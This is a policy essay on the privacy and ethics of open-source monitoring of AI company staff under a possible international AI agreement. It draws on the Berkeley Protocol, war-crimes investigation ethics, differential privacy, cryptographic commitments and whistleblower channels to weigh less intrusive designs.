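If an international verification body is immune from lawsuits, its own ethics rules may be the main restraint on how its analysts use public information about AI staff. War crimes investigators have already had to write such rules. They often begin work years after an atrocity, the government concerned may refuse to let them in, and few have the power to demand documents, so they depend on videos, posts and satellite images that anyone can find online. Much of this material is legal to collect, but a careless investigator can reveal where a witness lives or accuse the wrong person.

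### The Berkeley Protocol

The best-known rules are in OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, and the Berkeley centre wrote it because investigators and courts had been using online material in a largely ad hoc way. The Protocol is guidance rather than law, and it sets out 14 principles:

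| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Professional | Accountability, competency, objectivity, legality, security awareness |
| Methodological | Accuracy, data minimisation, preservation, security by design |
| Ethical | Dignity, humility, inclusivity, independence, transparency |

Some of these rules repeat what European privacy law already requires, but investigators can follow them where no such law applies. Data minimisation, for example, comes from the GDPR. It means that investigators should collect an item only if they can state a purpose for it, need it for that purpose and keep the collection proportionate. The Protocol favours choosing items by hand over copying them in bulk, though it allows bulk collection in some cases. Surplus data also costs money to store and review, and investigators who don't know what they hold can't protect it properly.

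The principle of preservation conflicts with keeping as little personal data as possible. Online posts often disappear, so investigators should save relevant ones while they can. This conflict would arise constantly with a staff register, because an analyst can detect a job change only by comparing a profile with an older version. The verification body could keep a dated note of the employer and role and discard the rest of the page.

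Investigators must also consider how much privacy a person could reasonably expect in a particular online space, even one open to anyone. The Protocol warns of the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are harmless on their own expose someone once an analyst combines them, as in the example of Wei Zhang's four traces. It adds that continuously watching a person or storing their data for a long time may require extra permission in some countries.

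British local councils have disagreed about when viewing a social media profile counts as surveillance. According to the legal researcher Millett, in *Open-Source Intelligence, Armed Conflict, and the Rights to Privacy and Data Protection*, some let staff view a profile up to three times before they need formal authorisation. Others require authorisation for every visit after the first, or once monitoring lasts more than a week. An analyst who viewed a profile each month to update the staff register would exceed even the three-visit limit in the fourth month.

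Before an investigation starts, the Berkeley Protocol calls for investigators to assess the threats to everyone involved, study who uses which online services, and write a plan. For the register, the study of online services would identify groups with few records, so that analysts draw weaker conclusions from missing information. Before saving an item, investigators should also consider whether it is relevant and reliable, whether it may disappear, whether it is safe to download, and what duties come with holding it.

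Investigators who monitor a profile over time should write down why they are watching it, who is responsible and how often they check. At ten minutes per profile, doing this for 5,000 profiles would take one analyst about 21 working weeks. The body could spare the time, but the reason recorded for almost everyone would be that they work at an AI company.

### Koenig's three steps and the Essex workbook

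Ethical principles can conflict. If investigators publish the exact spot where someone filmed a video, readers can check their findings, but attackers may be able to find the person who filmed it. Koenig (2024), in *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, proposes a method for such dilemmas. Koenig, who helped coordinate the Berkeley Protocol, recommends three steps:

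1. Find out what the law allows, given the investigator's profession, purpose and location.
2. Consult the profession's code of ethics, if it has one.
3. If the code gives no answer, weigh the options against safety, accuracy and dignity.

Safety covers the physical, digital and psychological wellbeing of everyone the investigation affects, including suspects and their families. Accuracy requires investigators to verify their material and try to disprove their own theories. Koenig recalls that Reddit users searching for the Boston Marathon bombers named a missing man who had nothing to do with the attack, which distressed his family. Dignity requires investigators not to treat people merely as a means to an end.

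These values came from work that also produced a University of Essex report. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) highlights the report's warning that investigators may interfere with the rights of the people they research. The Engine Room's *The Responsible Open Source Investigations Workbook* (2022) accompanies the report and turns its ideas into exercises. The workbook's two principles are that being able to do something doesn't mean one should, and that the ends do not necessarily justify the means.

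Team members mark their positions on a line from "never" to "yes" for several questions, such as whether they would use hacked data or a fake account, and then discuss their differences. They also write a plan for closing the project in an emergency. A plan for the staff register would have to specify who could order the register deleted if a government tried to seize it.

### A spouse's photographs

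Suppose an engineer on the staff register has stopped posting online. The engineer's spouse, who does not work in AI, posts public photographs from a new city with no known AI laboratory. An analyst must decide whether to record this.

The legal limits depend on who collects the data. In the United States, an analyst may generally look at an open page. Under the GDPR, the photographs are personal data about the spouse and possibly the engineer, so an institute in Paris could owe duties to both. A verification body with legal immunity might face no enforceable rule.

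The second step may not help either, because AI inspectors have no professional code. The closest guidance is an exercise on monitoring a suspect's friends and family in The Engine Room's workbook. One sample answer allows the monitoring but excludes the social media accounts of children under 16, and another allows it if the investigators publish nothing about these people. Neither answer covers what could happen if a body reported the information confidentially to governments.

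Arms control analysts have faced a similar dilemma. *Setting Your Moral Compass* (Hanham 2022), a workbook based on interviews with 25 analysts, describes a team that used posts by a suspect's mistress to show that the suspect was at the site of criminal activity. The team had no sign that she knew about the crime. Hanham asks whether publishing her data would put her at risk, and whether a wife or child would deserve different treatment.

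In the third step, safety is one reason not to record the photographs, since they might show the family's home or a child's school. They could also be misleading, because they could be old or from a holiday, or the couple may have separated or moved for the spouse's job. Recording them would also use the spouse to track someone else. The main argument for recording them is that an engineer can stop posting more easily than a whole family can.

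The analyst should therefore leave the photographs out of a routine update. If separate evidence, such as unexplained electricity use, pointed to a hidden project in the same city, it could be reasonable to note the city and date without the spouse's name or the pictures. Reviewers still couldn't check the note without its source, which identifies the spouse. The body could keep the link in a separate file, open only to reviewers, and delete it when the inquiry ended.

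The body should also ask the engineer for an explanation before drawing a conclusion. Another of Hanham's cases is a fictionalised version of a real one. In it, analysts found that a ship suspected of moving North Korean fuel legally belonged to a 72-year-old man living in a one-room house in Cambodia. The real analysts asked a news organisation with local knowledge to contact the owner, who had no idea that anyone had bought a ship in his name.

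### False identities

Professions differ on whether investigators may use false names online. Journalists are often barred from misrepresenting who they are, as Koenig explains, while human-rights researchers may use invented identities to protect themselves, their investigations and others. For example, a researcher who studies a militia under their real name could put their relatives in danger.

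The Berkeley Protocol recommends false identities for observing people safely but opposes using them to deceive anyone into giving access or information. Investigators may log in under an invented name to view material that is open to all users, if they keep records of the account. They should not use it to enter a closed group, see restricted posts or persuade someone to reveal information. The Protocol acknowledges that false names can violate a website's terms and says the most common penalty is losing access, although a court ruled against the company hiQ over its contractors' fake accounts.

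One of Hanham's cases closely resembles the staff register. A government agency hires a consultancy to follow scientists, engineers, students and interpreters on social media as they travel to countries where nuclear weapons technology might spread. The agency does not use fake accounts itself but expects the consultancy to, so that nobody notices the monitoring. A new analyst objects that the team doesn't know whether these people have done anything wrong. A colleague replies that it would be unethical to make staff use accounts that expose their relatives.

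A verification body could protect its staff without deceiving anyone, by viewing profiles while logged out or through an account in its own name. A fake account would mainly add secrecy, and hiding routine monitoring from 5,000 people under no suspicion is much harder to justify than hiding an inquiry from one war crimes suspect. If the body banned fake accounts, it would also have to ban its vendors from using them, or it could evade its own rule the way Hanham's client did.

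### Rules written with courts in mind

The Protocol is designed mainly to help investigators collect evidence that courts and official inquiries can use. It distinguishes such evidence from open-source intelligence, which is public information that helps officials make decisions. The staff register would mostly contain open-source intelligence.

The Protocol calls privacy a fundamental human right and links it to dignity, so Millett overstates in criticising the Protocol for asking investigators to respect privacy only because judges may otherwise exclude their evidence. Still, the risk of exclusion gives investigators who want to win a case a practical reason to respect privacy. A verification body does not have the same incentive, because it reports to governments, which could act on improperly obtained information without presenting it to a judge.

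Millett also describes how well-meaning organisations can cause harm. In one example, set in an unnamed country, an aid organisation publishes a map of camps for displaced people. The organisation conceals the location of a centre for former child soldiers, but the map shows which camp has received the most people. A charity then mentions on its blog that it is helping former child soldiers at the camp with the largest influx. An armed group combines the two sources, attacks the camp and kidnaps the children.

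The closest example to a verification body is the ceasefire monitoring mission that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran in Ukraine until 2022. A former member told Millett that the mission's drone footage accidentally revealed an unofficial crossing point to the authorities, who then restricted it. This made it harder for civilians to reach schools and workplaces. The mission was subject to few legal restraints, and the former member called its early drone work a "regulatory wild west".

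The mission discussed some flights with community leaders, but its risk assessments covered only the harm a crashing drone might cause. A verification body could make a similar mistake by assessing whether hackers could steal the staff register but not what would happen to engineers if governments used the data as planned.

### From alleged war crimes to ordinary jobs

The Berkeley Protocol is mainly for investigating alleged violations of international law, such as war crimes and torture. Investigators usually start with an event, such as the bombing of a hospital, and collect material about it. Building the staff register would mean collecting data on 5,000 people first and then looking for a violation. Almost none of them would be accused of anything, so it would be difficult to explain why any particular entry was relevant.

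Investigators sometimes use the seriousness of a crime to justify methods they would otherwise avoid. Hanham describes how Bellingcat bought leaked phone records and passenger lists in Russia to identify security agents who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning in 2020. Eliot Higgins, the head of Bellingcat, thought the scale of the case justified the purchase, and that refusing to use the data might have been unethical because the data could help prevent other assassinations. Several laboratories had identified a nerve agent, so there was already strong evidence of a crime. This reasoning would not justify buying the same kinds of records on thousands of engineers.

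Supporters of the register could answer that verification aims to prevent a disaster, and that inspectors who waited for proof might act too late. That is a good reason to look for early signs of a hidden project, but a weaker one for keeping files on everyone with the relevant skills, especially if inspectors could check organisations first.

Voluntary ethics rules also have limited effect when other organisations will do the work that one refuses. The head of one company told Hanham that he had refused to collect migrants' phone locations for a European government because he believed the government would use them to target vulnerable people. Other organisations did the work instead. The company head added that he might have answered differently if the targets had been people smugglers.

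### Suspicion by national origin

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. In 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

One defendant was Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee. An FBI agent testified that the inquiry began with a Google search and relied on a rough machine translation of Chinese material. Agents followed Hu and his son for more than a year without finding evidence of spying. Prosecutors then charged Hu with concealing links to a Chinese university. The first trial ended without a verdict, and a judge acquitted Hu in September 2021.

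The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign that bias had influenced its decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

Uneven checking can also make a biased suspicion look correct. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 people on the staff register are of Chinese origin, and 1% of staff work on hidden projects whatever their origin. The participants are then 20 people of Chinese origin and 30 others. If analysts closely examine half of the staff of Chinese origin but only a tenth of the rest, and recognise every participant they examine, they will find 10 and 3 participants on average. People of Chinese origin would then make up 77% of the known cases but 40% of the actual participants.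 Analysts might take the 77% as a reason to examine staff of Chinese origin even more closely.

The Protocol's principle of dignity includes non-discrimination. A verification body could hide names from the analysts who review flags, although a career history might still reveal someone's origin. It could also compare false-alarm rates between groups, but it would need data on people's origins, which a careful register would omit. An outside auditor could collect that data from a small sample of volunteers and report only the totals.

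### Threats against AI company staff

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat to employees from someone who had been associated with a protest group, according to Wired. The company advised staff to remove their badges when they left the offices and to avoid wearing its logo. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the suspect, a 20-year-old man, had been carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

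A leaked register could help a lone attacker more than it would help the state that killed Iran's nuclear scientists. An intelligence service has many other ways to find an engineer, but someone acting alone might not know whom to look for. OpenAI's advice about badges suggests that even the register's employer column could put people in danger. Executives can hire guards, but most of the 5,000 people on the register would have no such protection.

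Errors in a register could also endanger people outside the industry. In 2006 animal-rights activists in Los Angeles who were targeting a University of California researcher mistakenly left a firebomb at the home of an elderly neighbour. It failed to ignite. A register that confused two people with the same name could similarly lead an attacker to the wrong house.

### Researchers who withdraw from public work

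Two months after the failed firebombing, Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the same university, told activists "you win" and gave up research on monkeys. Activists had also harassed Ringach's family at home. The research was legal, and no government had asked Ringach to stop.

Official suspicion can have a similar effect. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for another. The results suggest that investigations of a few people can frighten many others, but worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the survey cannot separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of anti-Asian hostility during the pandemic.

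AI engineers could withdraw in less drastic ways, such as restricting their profiles, leaving their names off papers or skipping conferences. The staff register would count each of these as a possible sign of secret work. In the earlier example, 50 of the 5,000 people worked on a hidden project. If 5% of the other 4,950 became less visible because they disliked being monitored, the register would flag about 250 more people, five times the number on the hidden project.

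The register could also discourage people from helping inspectors. Engineers who know that inspectors keep files on them may hesitate to report a hidden project, for fear of being questioned about their own work and travel. This would be a serious loss, because Scher ranks whistleblowers above every other way of finding covert projects.

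## Ways to monitor with less personal data

A verification body may not need a staff register to notice that an AI company is recruiting heavily or has lost a group of specialists. It could ask companies for headcounts, inspect records that employers keep, or collect names only after other evidence has raised a concern. These methods would reveal less about individual engineers, but with each of them someone could still mislead the inspectors. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

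| Design | What the body learns | What it misses | Who could falsify the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcounts declared by companies | How many technical staff each company has | Small transfers and undeclared organisations | The company |
| Published statistics by team | Which kinds of work are growing or shrinking | People who change their work but not their team | The company, by relabelling teams or misusing statistical noise |
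| Employer-held records, opened on request | Names and roles in the records that inspectors open | Unopened records and people the employer left out | The company, when it writes the records |
| Named records after another indicator | Who may be involved in one suspected project | Projects that leave no other trace | Employers, and governments that supply false leads |
| A standing register of everyone | Job changes among all known specialists | Recent graduates, technicians and other unlisted people | Anyone who can edit a profile or an author list |

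### Headcounts and team statistics

If a company that says it only runs existing models declared its technical headcount each month, inspectors would learn whether it was recruiting as if it planned to train new ones. The headcount would not show them that five of its 400 technical staff had started work at an undeclared data centre while staying on the payroll.

The company could also lie about the total, so inspectors could compare it with payroll taxes and other financial records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies can forge such documents, but that forgery is harder when employees can safely report it. Scher suggests regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions that nobody is doing or planning banned research. These would cost little, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent violator.

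Statistics by team would be more useful once a ban on large training runs took effect. A company might report 60 people in the team that trained its largest models, then 10 a month later, with the other 50 now supporting customers. Inspectors could follow this change without knowing anyone's name. But the company could relabel the team and leave everyone doing the same work. Competitors could also use published figures to guess the company's plans.

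### Why small groups remain identifiable

Leaving out names gives little protection in a small team. If a company reports that three people work on a project, anyone who knows two of them can tell there is one more, and may be able to guess who it is.

Totals over large groups can also reveal information about individuals. In *Differential privacy in practice (easy version)*, the privacy researcher Ted gives the example of someone who knows the eye colour of everyone in a database except one person. An exact count of the people with green eyes would then reveal whether that last person has green eyes. A government that knew 399 of a company's 400 engineers could use the same subtraction to check whether a particular person was the 400th. AI tools that link scattered online records make such background knowledge easier to obtain.

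Companies often try to prevent this by withholding small numbers, but readers can sometimes recover them. If a company reports 400 technical staff, with 210 in products and 183 in infrastructure, and withholds the size of its only other team because it has fewer than ten members, readers can subtract to find that the team has seven.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a published figure can reveal about any one person, even to someone who knows everything about everyone else. It works by adding random noise. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results:

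P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

ε (epsilon) measures the possible loss of privacy, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. If a rival government thinks there is a 50% chance that an engineer is among the 400, a figure published with ε = 1 can raise that probability to at most 73%.

Headcounts are an easy case because adding or removing one person changes a count by only 1, as *Counting Queries*, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, explains. The company adds a random number to the true count. It draws that number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes numbers further from zero less likely. The distribution's scale must be 1/ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. At ε = 1, the added noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a true count of 400 would come out between 397 and 403 about 95% of the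 time.

A monthly series needs more noise because the same engineer can appear in all twelve headcounts. If the company used ε = 1 every month, the privacy loss could add up to 12 over the year, which would give almost no protection. To keep the total at 1, the company could use ε = 1/12 each month. The scale of the noise would then rise to 12 and its standard deviation to about 17.

A laboratory of 400 people would still be easy to detect, since about 95% of its published figures would fall between 364 and 436, but the noise would hide a transfer of five people. The difference between two months' figures includes the noise from both and has a standard deviation of 24, so inspectors could reliably notice a loss from one month to the next only if it were about 50 people or more. Comparing one six-month average with the next would reduce the standard deviation to about 10, and a lasting loss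 of 20 people would begin to be noticeable, but a secret training run could be over by then.

The noise doesn't shrink with the size of the group, so it distorts the counts for small teams proportionally more. At this setting, the member count for a team of 12 would be negative in about 18% of months.

Inspectors who care about transfers could ask for monthly departures instead of headcounts. If nobody leaves the same company twice in a year, each person affects only one of the twelve figures, and the company doesn't have to split its ε between them:

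| Release, with a total ε of 1 | Standard deviation of each figure | Would five people leaving together show? |
|---|---|---|
| One headcount | 1.4 | No, because there is nothing to compare it with |
| Twelve monthly headcounts | 17 | No |
| Twelve monthly counts of departures | 1.4 | Usually, if few others leave that month |

Departure counts can reveal the group because the method is designed to hide one person's departure, not five at once. They would not show why the five left, and they would miss anyone who joined a secret project while keeping their official job. For running totals over much longer series, statisticians often use the binary tree mechanism, which combines noisy subtotals. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) presents lower bounds on the error of any such method. Over only twelve months, adding up the noisy departure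 counts would be more accurate than using the binary tree mechanism.

LinkedIn has published similar statistics about hiring. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (Rogers, Rivera Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) describes monthly reports on which employers were hiring most in each country, region and industry. LinkedIn added noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 to each three-month count. It showed at most 20 employers per report and left out any whose noisy count was below about 40, so a laboratory that had hired 15 specialists would normally not appear. The protection was weaker than in the example above. One hire could affect four reports on the same date, each based on two noisy counts, for a total ε of 4.8.

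### What the noise costs inspectors

Noise can also help a company cheat. Biswas and Cormode (2022) warn in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* that a dishonest publisher could change a statistic and blame the difference on randomness. If a company with 400 staff reported 370, inspectors could not tell whether it had drawn an unusual random number or hidden 30 people. They could not ask to see the random number, because subtracting it from the reported figure would reveal the exact count.

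Biswas and Cormode's solution generates the noise by combining random numbers that the company keeps secret with others that it generates jointly with the verifier. The company then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the procedure, without revealing the noise. This would stop the company from choosing noise that suits it, but the company could still leave people off the original staff list.

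Adding noise to data can cause disputes even when it is done in good faith. In 2021 Alabama sued over the use of differential privacy in the American census, partly because it made the figures less accurate. A government that faced an inspection because of a noisy headcount would probably make the same complaint. NIST considers differential privacy relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) should help a verification body judge software vendors' promises.

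The body could receive exact figures in confidence and publish only noisy ones. This seems a reasonable compromise for a company's total headcount, but for a team of three it would depend on how well the body kept the exact figures confidential.

### Records that stay with the employer

Inspectors who need more than totals could leave the names with the employer. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations keep records of important activities, such as meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, and hand over selected records on request. Scher thinks companies would accept this more readily than auditors stationed in their offices, but that it would provide weaker evidence. A company could likewise save a dated copy of its staff list each month and show inspectors only the entries they request.

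A cryptographic commitment would stop the company from rewriting old lists. Harack and colleagues recommend this tool for declarations that a government does not want to reveal immediately. For a staff list, it could work as follows:

1. The company adds some random characters to the March list, so that nobody can discover its contents by guessing.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, and sends inspectors only the string.
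3. If inspectors later need the March list, the company gives them the file and they run the same program.
4. If the company has removed even one name, the strings will not match.

If the company committed to each entry separately, it could open a few without exposing the others. Suppose 20 of the 400 entries are false and inspectors choose 30 at random. They have about an 80% chance of opening at least one false entry, but they must still recognise it as false, perhaps by asking to meet the person. The commitment cannot prove that the list was complete. If the company left its secret team off in March, opening the list in September would not reveal the omission.

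*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests an AI system that would examine sensitive data and output only a harmless result. For example, it might report whether anyone on a staff list had worked at a suspected site. The paper estimates that the system would take one to four years to develop. Both sides would have to trust it, since a hidden instruction could make it leak the list or change the answer.

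The MIRI draft provides another reason to leave names with employers. Article X requires the draft's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, so any staff record that reached the body would also reach both governments.

### What employment law requires

A headcount would rarely raise problems under employment law, but a list of names could. In France, an employer must tell employees about any method of collecting their personal information before using it. In Germany, a works council elected by staff must agree before the company introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The council loses this power where a statute already specifies what the company must do, so a law implementing an AI agreement could remove the need for its consent.

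An agreement with the works council doesn't make every transfer of staff data lawful. A German company copied staff data to its American parent's server to test new personnel software. Its works agreement allowed it to send details such as names and work email addresses, but the company also sent salaries and home addresses. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such agreements must satisfy the GDPR's ordinary rules, including the requirement that data processing be necessary. A German court later awarded €200 to the employee who had sued. An AI company should therefore send inspectors only the fields they need.

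Monitoring software on work devices would face stricter limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. The Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

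American employers have more freedom to share names and job titles, but the Americans with Disabilities Act requires them to keep confidential most medical information they obtain about staff. A company could not simply hand over medical records to prove that an engineer's long absence was innocent.

### Collecting names after another indicator

Names are more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search. In the earlier example of 200 organisations, the departure of several specialists raised the probability of a hidden project from 1% to about 7%. If unexplained electricity use had already raised that probability to 20% at one organisation, the same departures would raise it to 67%, provided the two signals were independent. Inspectors might then need files on 30 people instead of 5,000.

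Investigators who start after an alarm would normally have no record of who worked where before it. The employers' committed lists could fill that gap, because inspectors could, for example, ask for the March list in September without having held any names in the meantime.

This design depends on the first indicator, which a few researchers with ordinary hardware might never produce. A government could also submit false intelligence about a rival company to learn the names of that company's best engineers. A standing register could raise the first alarm itself, but it would require keeping files on thousands of people and investigating many false alarms.

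### Paying scientists to do other work

The International Science and Technology Center collected information about weapons scientists by offering them work. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed its founding agreement in 1992, when the collapse of the Soviet economy had left many scientists poorly paid or unpaid. It began work in Moscow in 1994. Research institutes proposed civilian projects and named the people who would take part. The Center paid those people directly and could audit the projects. The personal data it held was therefore mostly about people who wanted its funding.

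Many scientists worked on the Center's projects only part-time, and the Center learned little about what they did the rest of the time. American government auditors noted in 2001 that the State Department could do little to monitor this other work. Institutes could also misdescribe their staff. In a similar American programme, auditors found in 2007 that more than half of the scientists in the projects they reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

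Even so, the payments may have reduced the danger. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about 20% would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to consider it. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Center, which later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

Scher and colleagues expect that an AI agreement could also leave specialists unemployed, and see incentives as a complement to penalties. Their draft would still allow work on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Paying specialists to do this work would cost far more per person than the Center's grants did. At an assumed $400,000 each, supporting 5,000 people would cost $2 billion a year. Inspectors would also learn nothing from the programme about engineers who never applied, including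 any whom a secret project had already hired.

### Interviews with safeguards

Inspectors can question people without keeping files on everyone, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets them interview staff at the sites they inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends interviewing AI staff in neutral locations and guaranteeing their safety. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance, so an engineer could confirm what a team was doing without revealing trade secrets. They also suggest that a national verification office could hire foreign citizens as interviewers.

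Harack and colleagues think interviews can work well when little is at stake. In a serious dispute, a government could keep witnesses away from inspectors and staff a secret project with loyal people who would not tell the truth even if the law required it. Governments might also refuse all interviews, because one careless answer could reveal a military secret.

Inspectors could reduce the first problem by choosing interviewees at random from a committed staff list, which would stop a company from sending only its most trusted employees. Random selection would not help them find people who were never on the list.

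Scher also includes polygraphs and research into better lie detection in the catalogue of mechanisms, because even weak signals could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing such technology because governments could abuse it. Their case is stronger, since a state could also use a reliable lie detector on dissidents and whistleblowers.

### Whistleblower channels

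A whistleblower channel doesn't need a list of engineers, because people decide for themselves whether to come forward. Scher points to an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud a reward of 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, forbid retaliation, and cancel confidentiality agreements meant to prevent reporting.

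Baker and colleagues also propose letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and meet regularly with inspectors. An engineer who knew that a training run was much larger than declared could then tell the inspectors. Holding regular meetings with everyone would make it harder for the employer to work out who had reported a problem.

Harack and colleagues consider an even more private version, in which each member of a designated group regularly visits a neutral site and answers yes or no. Inspectors and the government would see only the combined result. But if 1% of 400 employees pressed the wrong button or lied because of a grudge, inspectors would receive four false reports.

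They still doubt that whistleblowing would work inside armed forces or secret government projects. The government could hide the violation from the people in the scheme, choose loyal staff or threaten their families. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic because large groups struggle to keep secrets, and because tampering with chips to fool inspectors would require even more accomplices.

The chance that a participant reports a project depends heavily on the project's size. If each participant independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, compared with 11% for a project of a dozen. Automation would make small projects more common, although Baker and colleagues expect that companies would still need people to lead projects and to build and maintain data centres.

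The MIRI draft would need a correction before a Chinese or American engineer could safely use its whistleblower channel. One clause lets the technical body disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to give both governments everything it receives, and the draft doesn't specify which clause takes priority. If an engineer reported a secret government project, the report and the engineer's identity could reach that same government.

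### Safeguards for a named record

Any design that lets inspectors collect names needs rules for each record. Suppose satellite images show a large, unexplained power connection at an industrial site, and inspectors want to know whether 30 specialists who left a nearby company work there. They could follow six rules:

1. Write down the purpose, which here is to find out whether these people work at this site. Using the file to study their politics or recruit them would break the rule.
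2. Name the trigger, which must be evidence other than staff data. The power connection would qualify, but an engineer's nationality or decision to stop posting online would not.
3. Get approval from someone outside the investigation.
4. Set a deletion date, such as six months after the file's creation.
5. Give the engineer a way to see and correct the file, with a delay only while notice would endanger the inquiry.
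6. Take no decision on staff data alone, whether to request an interview, search a home, refuse a visa or accuse someone publicly.

Scher suggests having an international judge, whose appointment the host country has accepted, approve international search warrants. The same judge could approve access to named records. This would give the host country some confidence in the process without letting it veto each inquiry or warn the people involved. The judge would have to see the evidence that triggered the inquiry, so governments that supplied secret intelligence would need to agree in advance to let the judge see it.

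Extending the deletion date should require a new approval and a new reason. A job change must not automatically restart the retention period, as it did in Kaspr's database. The body would also have to tell every government that received a copy of the data to delete it, but could not check those governments' intelligence files. Where possible, it should therefore share a conclusion about the site and withhold the names, which would mean changing the MIRI draft's rule on unfiltered sharing.

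If the file had confused two engineers named Zhang Wei, reviewers with the power to settle such disputes could compare the employer's records with evidence from the site and order a correction. If the power connection turned out to supply an aluminium smelter, the inspectors should delete all 30 files immediately rather than wait for the six months to end.
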